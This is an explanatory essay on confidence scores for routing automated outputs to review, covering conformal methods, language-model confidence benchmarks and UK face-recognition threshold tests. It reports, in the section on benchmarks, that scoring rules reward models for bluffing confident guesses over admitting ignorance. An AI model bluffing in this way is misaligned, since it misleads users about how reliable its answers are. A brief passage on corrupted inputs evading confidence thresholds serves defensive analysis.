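Conformal prediction builds a margin of error from a batch of checked cases, and it works even when the scores are poor. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing it in the late 1990s. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) begins with a four-step version. The example that follows applies those steps to age-estimation software that a shop might use for alcohol sales, with invented numbers.

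1. Train the software, keeping some photographs aside.
2. Run it on nine of those photographs, of people whose true ages the developer knows, and record the size of each error. In order, the errors are 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 3, 4, 5 and 8 years.
3. Choose a target, say 80%, and multiply it by the number of photographs plus one, rounding up if necessary. Here 0.8 × 10 = 8, so take the eighth error, which is 5 years.
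4. Report every new estimate with a margin of 5 years either way. A customer whose estimated age is 27 gets a range of 22 to 32.

The range will contain the true age at least 80% of the time if the new customer comes from the same population as the nine people in the photographs. In that case, the new error is equally likely to hold any rank among the ten errors. It therefore has an 8 in 10 chance of being among the eight smallest, which would make it no larger than 5 years.

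The argument holds even for bad software, which makes larger errors and so gets a wider margin. A higher target also widens the margin. A 90% target uses the ninth error, so the margin grows to 8 years. A 95% target would need a tenth error, which doesn't exist, so the method can only return an unlimited range. When the software chooses among labels instead of estimating a number, the method returns a set of labels, and a long list indicates doubt.

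### Limiting confidently wrong outputs

*Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea from ranges to other kinds of loss, provided that making the system more cautious never increases the loss on any case. Routing meets this condition if the loss is 1 for every confidently wrong output and 0 for everything else, because raising the threshold can remove such outputs but never add them.

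*CARE* (2026) uses a rule for choosing a threshold when losses lie between 0 and 1 to limit invented content in summaries of medical documents. For each setting, the rule adds up the losses on n checked cases, adds 1, and divides the total by n + 1. It then selects the least cautious setting at which the result is no higher than the target.

Suppose a company has checked 99 answers and wants a limit of 5%.

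| Threshold | Accepted | Accepted and wrong | (Wrong + 1) ÷ 100 | Error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90 | 12 | 13% | 13% |
| 0.7 | 70 | 7 | 8% | 10% |
| 0.8 | 50 | 4 | 5% | 8% |
| 0.9 | 20 | 1 | 2% | 5% |

The lowest of these thresholds that meets the target is 0.8. The extra 1 stands for the next answer, on the pessimistic assumption that it will be wrong and the system will accept it. The chance that the next answer is both wrong and accepted is then at most 5%, averaged over possible batches of 99 checked answers and possible next answers, provided that all the answers come from the same source.

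The method is not overly cautious either. Under some technical conditions, the average loss stays within 2/(n + 1) of the target, or two percentage points in this example. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tested it on software that outlines growths in images of the gut, with a target of missing at most 10% of a growth's pixels on average. Across 1,000 random splits of the data, each with 1,000 images for calibration, the software missed an average of 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. A customer with one batch of calibration images could therefore easily end up slightly above 10%.

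The last column of the table is easy to misread. At a threshold of 0.8, 4 of the 50 accepted answers are wrong, an error rate of 8%. The 5% limit applies to all answers, including those that go to a reviewer, so a user who sees only accepted answers faces a higher rate. Most people would probably take "5% risk" to mean the error rate among the answers they receive.

Limiting that rate is harder because it doesn't always fall when the threshold rises. If the highest-scoring answer is wrong, a threshold just below its score accepts only that answer, so the error rate is 100%. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that raising the threshold never lowers accuracy if and only if no band of scores is more accurate than the outputs above it. Suppose outputs scored from 0.8 to 0.9 are right 90% of the time, and those above 0.9 only 70%. Raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 would then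 make the accepted outputs less accurate.

For losses that can rise and fall like this, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues show that the standard rule can miss its target by an arbitrary amount. Later work partly fixes this. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) accepts a threshold only if every stricter one also passes on the checked data, which rules out thresholds that pass by luck. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) proves a guarantee with some slack, which shrinks as the number of checked cases grows and increases with how far the chosen threshold moves when one case is left out. The threshold should barely move if the score ranks well, but it can move a long way if the error rate hovers around the target over a wide range of scores.

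In the example, holding the error rate among accepted answers to 5% would require a threshold of 0.9. Coverage would fall from about 50% to 20%, and the error estimate would be based on one wrong answer out of 20, so a second error would double it to 10%.

### What an average leaves out

These guarantees apply to a procedure used many times and don't make any particular answer safe. A customer whose estimated range is 22 to 32 is either in that range or not, and the 80% describes how often such ranges are right across customers and batches of test photographs. If the nine test photographs were unusually easy, the margin would be too small for every customer until the developer recalibrated the software. A larger batch makes this less likely.

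A method can also be accurate on average but nearly always fail for one group. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, imagine a doctor whose predictions about blood pressure are right for 95% of patients overall. The predictions could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as they were right more than 95% of the time for older patients. The shop's legal risk comes from customers under 18, and if few of the test photographs showed teenagers, a good overall figure would be little evidence that the method works for them.

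Mathematicians have proved that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give a useful guarantee that holds for each individual. For continuous data, the ranges would have to be infinitely wide on average. Barber and colleagues therefore considered a weaker guarantee of 95% for every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of patients. A crude way to get it is to demand 99.5% overall. Even if every error then fell in one such subgroup, 0.5% of all patients would be at most 5% of that group. But ranges wide enough for 99.5% may be too wide to be useful. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better if it must protect every possible subgroup of that size without assumptions about the data.

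A developer can protect groups named in advance by calibrating separately for each one, such as teenagers and adults, or each hospital, provided every group has enough checked cases. Protecting groups that nobody thought of is still not possible.

### When conditions change

Every proof above assumes that the checked cases and the new one are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, so nothing would distinguish the new case if they were all shuffled together. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) notes that practical settings may violate this assumption. For example, a new supplier with a different invoice layout would violate it, as would a change of camera.

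When the company moves to harder contracts, the share of right answers falls from six in ten to three in ten. Suppose right and wrong answers are each as likely as before to score 0.8. Answers scored 0.8 will now be right 53% of the time, and those scored 0.4 will be right 16% of the time. With the threshold still at 0.7, the error rate among accepted answers rises from 20% to 47%, although neither the software nor its ranking of answers has changed.

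If the company knows the new base rate, it can correct the scores with the same odds calculation as for the face search. It can also correct for a known change in the mix of inputs. If invoices from one supplier are twice as common as they were in the calibration batch, each of that supplier's invoices in the batch should count double. This works only if the software is as accurate on that supplier's invoices as it was before.

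When conditions change in an unknown way, *Conformal Risk Control* provides a bound that loosens as the new conditions move away from the old. The distance between them is the largest difference between any event's probability under the old conditions and its probability under the new ones. To estimate this distance, a company would need checked cases from the new conditions, which it could use to recalibrate instead.

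Changes in the data can also damage the ranking, which rescaling the scores cannot fix. Doku tested confidence scores on film ratings, training on one period and testing on a later one. Accuracy should rise with the threshold, but a score based on how many ratings the system had seen broke this pattern three times. Abstaining at random broke it no more often. The system had plenty of old ratings, but people's tastes had changed. Signals that accounted for recency, or for disagreement between several models, reduced the violations to one or two. Rabanser and Papernot found that the gap between real and ideal routing widened as they distorted images more severely, and they describe the resulting systems as "over-confidently wrong".

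### Why unfamiliar inputs can get high scores

The caution zone often misses such cases, because software often does not give low scores to inputs unlike anything in its training data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an aeroplane. Its score measures how clearly one of the known labels beats the other. Its training gave it no way to measure whether either label is appropriate.

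A typical classifier computes a raw score for each label and converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%. With two labels, the shares depend only on the difference between the raw scores. If the aeroplane gets 8 for "dog" and 2 for "cat", the difference of 6 becomes a confidence of 99.8% in "dog". Raw scores of −2 and −8 would give the same confidence, even though both labels fit badly.

*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves a stronger result for a very common type of neural network. As almost any input moves away from the origin in a straight line, the confidence in one label approaches 100%. This happens because these networks divide the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the raw scores change at a constant rate. The line eventually enters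 a region it never leaves, where the raw scores drift steadily apart. If the difference between two labels' scores grows by 0.1 per unit of distance, it reaches 10 after 100 units, which is a confidence of 99.995%.

Hein and colleagues point out that neither temperature scaling nor a reject option solves this, because both work from the same output scores. The theorem doesn't apply directly to photographs, because it needs inputs that can grow without bound and pixel values are bounded. The researchers nevertheless found noise images that received high confidence.

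Researchers have proposed several remedies that change the network or its training. Hein and colleagues trained networks to give low confidence on noise images, which also lowered their confidence on unrelated photographs. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) accounts for uncertainty about the network's parameters instead of using a single best estimate. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds an extra class designed to outweigh the ordinary labels for inputs far from the training data.

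Li and colleagues doubt that such fixes solve the underlying problem, particularly for inputs that are new but not extreme. They trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A detection method that measures how far an input's internal representation lies from those of the training images scored 0.537 on the pairwise measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. The training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, and its representations of the two largely overlapped.

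## Benchmark tests of language models' confidence signals

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and computes probabilities only for the next token, whereas an image classifier scores a fixed list of labels. Alves and Vermeersch (2026) point out in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* that none of these token probabilities is the probability that the whole answer is right. A developer who wants a confidence score for a chatbot's answer therefore has to construct one.

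### Where the score comes from

Token probability is the confidence source that requires the least extra computation, because the model calculates it anyway. For an answer of N tokens, the usual score is the Nth root of the product of their probabilities. If an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and the score is about 0.71.

The average probability of a model's tokens measures how expected the wording is. A right answer can score low because there are several natural ways to phrase it, and a popular misconception can score high because it is common in the training text. The signal's usefulness also depends on which tokens the developer counts. In Alves and Vermeersch's tests, averaging over the answer alone gave 0.80 on the pairwise measure of discrimination, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging over everything the model wrote, most of which was formatting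 and explanation, gave 0.64. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet may not supply the probabilities.

A developer can get self-stated confidence from any chatbot by asking it to write a number, such as a probability from 0 to 1, next to its answer. That number is generated text like the rest of the answer, and *ConfidenceBench* cautions that it may partly reflect how the request was worded.

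A third method is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and check how often the answers agree. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* gives the rationale that answers a model makes up for lack of knowledge tend to vary between attempts. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the right date is in autumn. Checking for agreement would have flagged all three answers.

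Agreement between answers doesn't prove that they are correct, though. When the same researchers asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", all ten answers were either 2 or 3. The right answer is 1, so at least five of the ten attempts gave the same wrong number.

Semantic entropy, which Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues applied to hallucinations in *Nature* in 2024, groups sampled answers by meaning, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" don't count as a disagreement. In its simplest form, the score is the sum of −p ln p over all the groups, where p is the share of answers in each group. Ten answers with one meaning give 0, an even split between two meanings gives 0.69, and ten different meanings give 2.30. Ten samples take about ten times as much computing as one, which is why Alves and Vermeersch left repeated sampling out of their comparison.

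Developers can also use a model as a judge, which may be a different model or the same one in a fresh request. The judge receives the question and the answer and returns a probability that the answer is right. Its biases affect the score. A recent variant, the typed-decision model, returns the probability without writing any text.

The last method, a trained probe, uses the model's internal state rather than anything the model writes about itself. The internal state is a long list of numbers that the model computes for each position in the text. Alves and Vermeersch's probe takes the 2,304 numbers at the last token of the answer, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up with a constant and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. The weights come from training on answers that a person or program has already graded. A probe therefore needs graded answers and access to the model's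 internal state. Customers of closed commercial models don't have that access, so for those models Alves and Vermeersch trained substitutes that use only the text of the question, any accompanying passage and the answer.

### One small model, 10,705 answers

The comparison used a single model, a 2-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2, which is very small by current standards. Nearly all the questions came from SQuAD, a public collection in which the answer appears in a given passage. The rest came from TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions. A program graded the model's answers against reference answers. The researchers trained the probe and the text-only substitutes on about 88,000 graded answers, then compared all the signals on another 10,705, of which 81% were correct.

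The table gives each signal's coverage at the threshold where the accepted answers reached a target accuracy. It also gives each signal's calibration error, which is based on ten groups of answers sorted by score. The error is the average gap between a group's average score and its accuracy, with larger groups given more weight.

| Signal | Discrimination | Calibration error | Coverage at 90% accuracy | At 95% | At 97% |
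|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained probe | 0.88 | 0.22 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Best text-only substitute at 95% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probability | 0.80 | 0.11 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Typed-decision model | 0.74 | 0.07 | 57.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Same model as judge | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Self-stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The signals with the lowest calibration error are in the bottom half of the table. Self-stated confidence has a calibration error of only 0.07, but no threshold on it reaches even 90% accuracy. The model gave only eight different values across all its answers, and nearly always the same one. The scores are therefore close to the flat score in the contract example, and they look calibrated because the usual value was not far from the base rate.

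The probe's scores, by contrast, were too low, partly because of how the researchers weighted right and wrong answers in training. A standard rescaling cut its calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 without changing how it ranked the answers. The same rescaling brought the error of every signal in the table to 0.02 or less, so the signals then differed mainly in how well they ranked answers.

Scaled to 10,000 answers, the results include about 1,900 errors. At the 95% target, the probe accepts 6,210 answers, of which about 310 are wrong and go out without a warning. The other 3,790 go to reviewers, and about 1,590 of them, more than two in five, are wrong. A random sample of 3,790 answers would contain about 720 errors. To reach the same accuracy, reviewers would need to check 8,460 answers with token probability and all 10,000 with self-stated confidence.

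The 310 is a minimum that holds only if reviewers catch every error sent to them. If they miss one in five, another 318 errors get through, which roughly doubles the total.

The 5% error rate is also an average over all the accepted answers, and those just above the threshold are wrong more often. Moving from the 95% target to the 97% target sends another 2,390 answers to review, of which about 195, or 8%, are wrong. With the costs used earlier to illustrate Chow's rule, 100 for an error and 5 for a review, accepting these answers costs about 19,500 and reviewing them costs about 12,000. A company with those costs should therefore choose the 97% target.

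Alves and Vermeersch conclude that the probe does much better than the judge because the internal state carries more information about correctness than the model can put into words when asked. The difference could also come from training, since the probe learned from tens of thousands of graded answers to similar questions and the judge learned from none. Text-only substitutes, which had the same training as the probe but without the internal states, recovered about half of the probe's advantage over the judge, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

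### The same signals on new questions

Thresholds often look better on the data used to choose them. To check for this, the researchers chose each threshold on nine tenths of the answers and tested it on the rest. The probe's coverage hardly changed. One of the substitutes did less well. Its threshold for 97% accuracy gave 94.2%, so its error rate was nearly double the intended 3%.

A harder test used 8,724 questions from six datasets not used in the training, on subjects from biomedicine to film plots. The language model did worse on these, getting only 65% right. The probe still ranked answers better than any other signal on every dataset, with an average discrimination of 0.82. But at a fixed threshold of 0.5, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 5% to 12%.

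Choosing a new threshold restored the 95% accuracy but reduced coverage from 62.1% to 20.7%. The 20.7% is a best case, because the researchers chose the threshold on the same answers they used to measure it. Coverage with every other signal was at most 0.4%. The base rate and the quality of the ranking had both changed, and it is impossible to tell from the data how much each contributed.

The study has other limits. SQuAD supplied 98.5% of the main test, and its task, finding a phrase in a passage, is unusually simple. On the 164 TruthfulQA answers alone, the judge scored 0.66 and the probe 0.62, a difference well within the margin of error. Both collections are public, so the model may have seen them in training. Alves and Vermeersch work for Egen AI, a consulting company that paid for the study, and have not released their code. Most importantly, a 2-billion-parameter model's poor performance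 at rating its own answers is weak evidence of how well far larger models would do.

Size isn't everything, however. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model for one narrow job: reading a clinical trial report and deciding whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, lowered it or made no significant difference. On 1,218 test questions the model was right 93% of the time with a calibration error of 0.017, comfortably inside a limit of 0.05 that Li had registered in advance. Among the 80% of answers with the highest confidence, 2.6% were wrong. That leaves roughly 64 of the 89 errors in the remaining fifth, where about one answer in four is wrong and a reviewer's time is well spent. (The test questions and their labels are public, so some of the accuracy could come from memory.)

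Li also tried sending an earlier version's least confident answers to a general model about eight times the size. Estimated accuracy fell at every referral rate, so the larger model apparently did worse than the smaller one on those cases.

Measurements of calibration error are uncommon. Li cites a systematic review of small language models in clinical medicine that found 11 eligible studies, none of which reported a calibration error.

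Typed-decision models, which vendors present as purpose-built for this kind of routing, have had mixed results so far. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) ran two of them on five content moderation tests. Confidence scores from one, Jev, were good enough to support selective review in several settings, though not consistently calibrated. Scores from the other, Laya, were less useful for ranking errors. Laya is also the typed-decision model in the table above, where it had excellent calibration but almost no coverage at 95%.

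### Stated confidence in frontier models

Outside researchers usually can't read the internal states of the largest commercial models and often can't get their token probabilities, so most tests of these models rely on self-stated confidence. The results are much better than Gemma's on some tasks and very poor on others.

*ConfidenceBench* put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each. Some were puzzles or sums, and others were about details that hardly anyone could know offhand, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter book or the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. With four options, someone who guesses at random and always reports 25% confidence gets a Brier score of 0.1875 (lower is better). Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tied for the best score, 0.103. Five of the 15 models scored worse than this guesser would.

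A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Because this is only one person's score, it shows only that the best models are in a respectable range.

The distribution of the scores matters for routing. Claude Opus 4.6's scores were spread over the whole scale, and its higher-scored answers were right more often, so a threshold could help separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst Brier score (0.367), gave nearly all its answers scores either near 25% or above 80%. Larger models did better than smaller ones from the same generation, and GPT-5 did better at its standard reasoning setting (0.117) than at its lowest (0.141). These differences partly reflect accuracy, since the Brier score rewards right answers as well as calibrated confidence. Newer models were not always better. Flash-Lite, for example, was among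 Google's most recent.

Tests on longer tasks show that calibration depends heavily on the model. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was easy to find and mildly overconfident when it was buried. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Such a constant gap would be easy to correct if the scores varied, but almost all were above 90. With buried evidence, a caution zone for scores from 60 to 89 would have flagged five answers, four of them wrong, and missed another 22 wrong answers that scored 90 or more.

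Models can also be overconfident. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) reports a test in which a model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry and then attempted them. Its average estimate was 62%, but it settled nine, or 10%.

| Stated chance | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.59 | 42 | 2 |
| 0.60 to 0.69 | 19 | 1 |
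| 0.70 to 0.79 | 17 | 3 |
| 0.80 to 0.89 | 8 | 3 |
| 0.90 or more | 1 | 0 |

These numbers are so poor as probabilities that reporting 50% for every conjecture would have given a better Brier score. They still ranked the conjectures usefully, with a discrimination of 0.71, far above the 0.57 for Gemma's self-stated confidence. A mathematician who tried only the 26 conjectures scored at 0.70 or higher could have got six of the nine solutions. Because there were only nine successes, the exact figures would probably differ on another set of problems.

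In a few recent models, stated confidence is reasonably well calibrated and ranks answers reasonably well, at least on the questions tested, so it is too simple to say that language models are overconfident.

All of these tests used questions asked in good faith. Confidence signals may stop tracking accuracy when someone deliberately alters the input. In the *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), corrupting part of the material given to Gemini 2.5 lowered its accuracy from 96.5% to 70.5%, while its average confidence fell from 99.7% to 98.5%. A confidence threshold tested on ordinary inputs offers little protection against someone trying to get past it.

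### Answering or abstaining

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, which amounts to a built-in caution zone. No model declined to answer in the test with buried evidence, where doing so earned no credit.

AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, rewards models for declining to answer rather than answering wrongly. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) built it from 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Right answers raise a model's score, wrong answers lower it and refusals do neither. Scores run from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test launched in November 2025, only four of 40 models scored above zero and the best scored 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

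A year later, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The revised test omits questions that had become too easy, so the scores probably understate the models' improvement.

The same page also ranks models by accuracy, which gives a different order, with Fable 5.1 first at 68% of all questions right. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which fits the published description, Fable 5.1 got about 22% wrong and left about 10% unanswered or partly answered. The page gives Gemini 4 Carbon a hallucination rate of 11%, meaning that of the questions it did not get right, it answered 11% wrongly and declined or partly answered the rest. Together with the net score, this implies about 59% right, 5% wrong and 37% declined or partly answered.

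Whether Fable 5.1 is the better choice depends on the user. It gives nine more right answers per hundred questions but also 17 more wrong ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Someone settling a pub quiz might accept that, but a pharmacist looking up a dose should not.

A low hallucination rate can mislead on its own, as can an error rate reported without coverage. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but isn't among the top three on the net score.

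### Do tests teach models to bluff?

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, argue that developers cause much of the problem themselves by how they grade models. Their argument has two parts, one for each main stage of training.

In the first stage of training, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this produces errors even if the text contains none. Their proof compares writing valid statements with the easier task of telling them from invalid ones. A model's rate of false statements is roughly at least twice its error rate on that easier task. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't tell true from false for people it has barely read about. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

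Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know" in such cases. The second part of the argument is that the usual tests discourage this answer. Most give one point for a right answer and none for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so guessing always gives a higher average score.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions reliably and have a one-in-four chance of getting each of the others right. One declines to answer the 40 doubtful questions and scores 60. The other guesses and scores about 70, but gives about 30 wrong answers that look just like its right ones. A company that chooses between versions of a model by their scores will keep the one that guesses.

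Kalai and colleagues checked ten widely used benchmarks, including tests of science, mathematics and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade answers on a scale, and its instructions may lead that model to score an honest refusal below an answer containing errors. The researchers conclude that adding a few specialised tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks reward guessing.

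Their remedy is to change the scoring of the main tests and tell the model about it. Each question would come with a confidence target t. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With a chance p of being right, answering is worth on average:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score from answering is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 9 points at a target of 0.9 and 3 points at 0.75. (The paper prints 2 for the latter, apparently by mistake.) With a penalty of 3, the cautious model in the example still scores 60, and the guesser's score falls to −20. The rule has the same logic as Chow's, with the penalties for errors and refusals chosen to produce the desired threshold.

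Testers could raise the confidence target step by step and check whether the model declines more questions and makes fewer mistakes, as it should. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration. The model would not need to state a probability. This approach suits chatbots better than a percentage beside every sentence, and it measures whether the answers the model does give are reliable enough, which is what users care about.

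The argument is convincing as an account of incentives, but it doesn't show how much of the bluffing comes from tests. Measuring that would require training similar models under different scoring rules and comparing them. IBM's news site, Think, describes a suggestive comparison from OpenAI. On a test of factual questions, the older o4-mini appeared slightly more accurate than a small GPT-5 model but guessed far more often and was wrong 75% of the time. However, the two models differ in many other ways. The rise in AA-Omniscience scores also fits the argument, but models that simply know more would score higher too.

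*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) also attributes models' overconfidence to training on human ratings. People often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so a model trained on those ratings learns to sound sure. Using another language model as the grader can make this worse. If this is right, new scoring rules for benchmarks would leave an important source of bluffing in place. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input, which would make some errors unavoidable under any training.

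OpenAI rejects that last conclusion in *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language version of the paper. The company accepts that no model will ever be 100% accurate, because some questions have no available answer, but it denies that hallucinations are inevitable, since a model can decline to answer. The disagreement is partly about the definition of a hallucination. In the proof, any mismatch with the truth counts, whereas OpenAI counts only false statements that a model makes.

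How often a model should decline to answer is harder to decide. Kate Soule, who manages IBM's Granite models, said in response to the paper that a model that answers "I don't know" to everything is not useful either. She expects hallucinations to persist and wants separate software to check statements against their sources. Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the paper, was wary of another possible fix, penalising "I don't know" less than a wrong word in the first stage of training. Nobody fully understands why that stage works as well as it does, and he warned that changing it could make models worse in other ways.

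Web search helps models by letting them look up what they don't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that a test with no penalty for errors still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes a test of three-turn conversations about law, medicine, research and programming, published in February 2026. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, gave false information in about 60% of cases without search and about 30% with it. For research questions, search cut the share of faulty references from 38.6% to 7%. But in 29.5% of cases the content still didn't match the source, so a working link was weak evidence that the statement beside it was true.

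## Tests of match scores and other specialist signals

A face match or a predicted protein structure is easier to grade than a chatbot's answer, because there is usually one correct result to compare it with. Tests of such specialist software mostly find that its scores rank outputs well. But the same score can mean different things depending on the person in the photograph, the quality of the image or the type of protein.

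### One threshold, unequal error rates

Police forces across the UK search the Police National Database with face-matching software from Cognitec. *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software by the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute. The testers had photographs of 401 volunteers (actors, extras and police cadets) and about 180,000 reference images, nearly all custody photographs of other people. They ran 3,513 searches in which the reference images included the person being searched for, and 3,914 in which they did not.

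With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. But it also returns a list of strangers whenever a search has no true match. The table shows the results at five thresholds. The false positive rates are shares of the searches with no true match.

| Threshold | True matches found | False positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
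| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Ethnicity alone doesn't explain the pattern. At 0.80 the rate for Black men was only 0.4%, and people aged 21 to 29 had a rate of 5.2%, compared with 0.1% for those over 41. The exact ratios are uncertain because the volunteers included only 60 Black women and the rate for White subjects reflects at most one or two false matches. The standard error on the 9.9% is 2.6 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. Chance is still very unlikely to explain the gap between White subjects and the other two groups.

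These differences affect how likely a match is to be right. Suppose that, in every group, one in ten of the people the police search for is in the database. At a threshold of 0.80, 1,000 searches for Black women would return about 99 right matches and 89 wrong ones. The same number of searches for White people would return about 99 right matches and probably no wrong ones. A match would therefore be right about 53% of the time for Black women and more than 99% of the time for White people.

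A single caution zone therefore protects people unequally. Suppose a police force acts on scores above 0.90 and sends anything from 0.80 to 0.90 to a reviewer. Every false match above 0.80 in the test fell in this zone, so only the reviewer could catch them. If the reviewer wrongly accepts one in ten of these false matches in every group, about 1% of searches for Black women who are not in the database would end in a wrong match, compared with 0.004% of those for White people.

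The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false match usually puts at risk somebody in the database who looks similar to the person in the police's photograph, rather than that person. The testers gave each group equal weight and looked at who came first when the right person was absent. Without a threshold, the top candidate was a Black woman in 20% of searches and a White man in 13%. With a threshold of 0.70, only 34% of searches returned anybody, and 37% of the top candidates in those searches were Black women, compared with 4% who were White men. The threshold therefore made both groups safer but helped White men far more, since as a share of all searches, Black women fell from 20% to about 13% and White men from 13% to about 1%.

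Police don't search for equal numbers of people from each group, so the testers reweighted the searches to match arrest figures. White men then made up 29% of the top candidates and Black women 9%. Whom the police search for can therefore affect who comes under suspicion more than the software's bias does.

Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches, but the software then missed more true matches for some groups than for others. It found 97.9% of true matches for Asian subjects, 91.3% for White subjects and 86.9% for Black subjects. A missed match seldom harms the person in the photograph, although investigators may lose a lead. A threshold of 0.85 looks like a reasonable compromise on these images, since the software still found 97.4% of true matches and no group's false positive rate was above 1.2%.

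The real database holds about 19 million searchable images, roughly 100 times as many as the testers used, according to the British government's *Summary* (2025) of the test. If each comparison were as likely to produce a false match as in the test, the 0.2% rate at 0.85 would rise to nearly 20%. This is only a rough estimate, because the two databases differ in their mix of people. The *Summary* stresses that a trained operator and an investigating officer check every potential match. The laboratory tested the software alone, so its figures don't show how many false matches these checks catch.

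### Perfect results on good photographs

Better software can remove much of this problem. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports the same searches run with an algorithm from Idemia, which the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, chose for a new face-matching service. The right person came first in all 3,513 searches. True matches scored between 3,981 and 18,922, while searches with no true match never produced a score above 3,051. Any threshold in the gap, such as 3,500, therefore gave no errors of either kind for any group.

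Outside the gap, the differences returned. At a threshold of 2,010, the false positive rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for White women, though the differences by ethnicity and sex were not statistically significant. At 7,727, the algorithm found 97.4% of true matches for Asian subjects and 92.5% for Black subjects, and this difference was significant. (The testers left out comparisons between a pair of identical twins, whose scores against each other were as high as those of true matches.)

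Whether the gap persists in police work depends on the size of the database and the quality of the photographs. A larger database may not close it. The false positive rate fell from 5% to 1% as the threshold rose from 2,010 to 2,343. If it kept falling at that pace, a database 100 times larger would need a threshold of about 3,300 to hold the rate at 1%, which is still below the score of the lowest-scoring true match.

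Image quality is the greater worry. The test photographs were generally good, with about 200 pixels between the eyes, and photographers retook most pictures that were blurred or showed closed eyes. The perfect result is therefore good evidence about clear photographs but weak evidence about the security camera, dashcam or doorbell footage that police often start with. The National Physical Laboratory warns that scores can shift with image quality, so a force may need a different threshold for its own images. If blur lowers a true match's score from 3,981 to 2,500, a threshold of 3,500 will miss it, and a threshold low enough to find it will also return some false matches.

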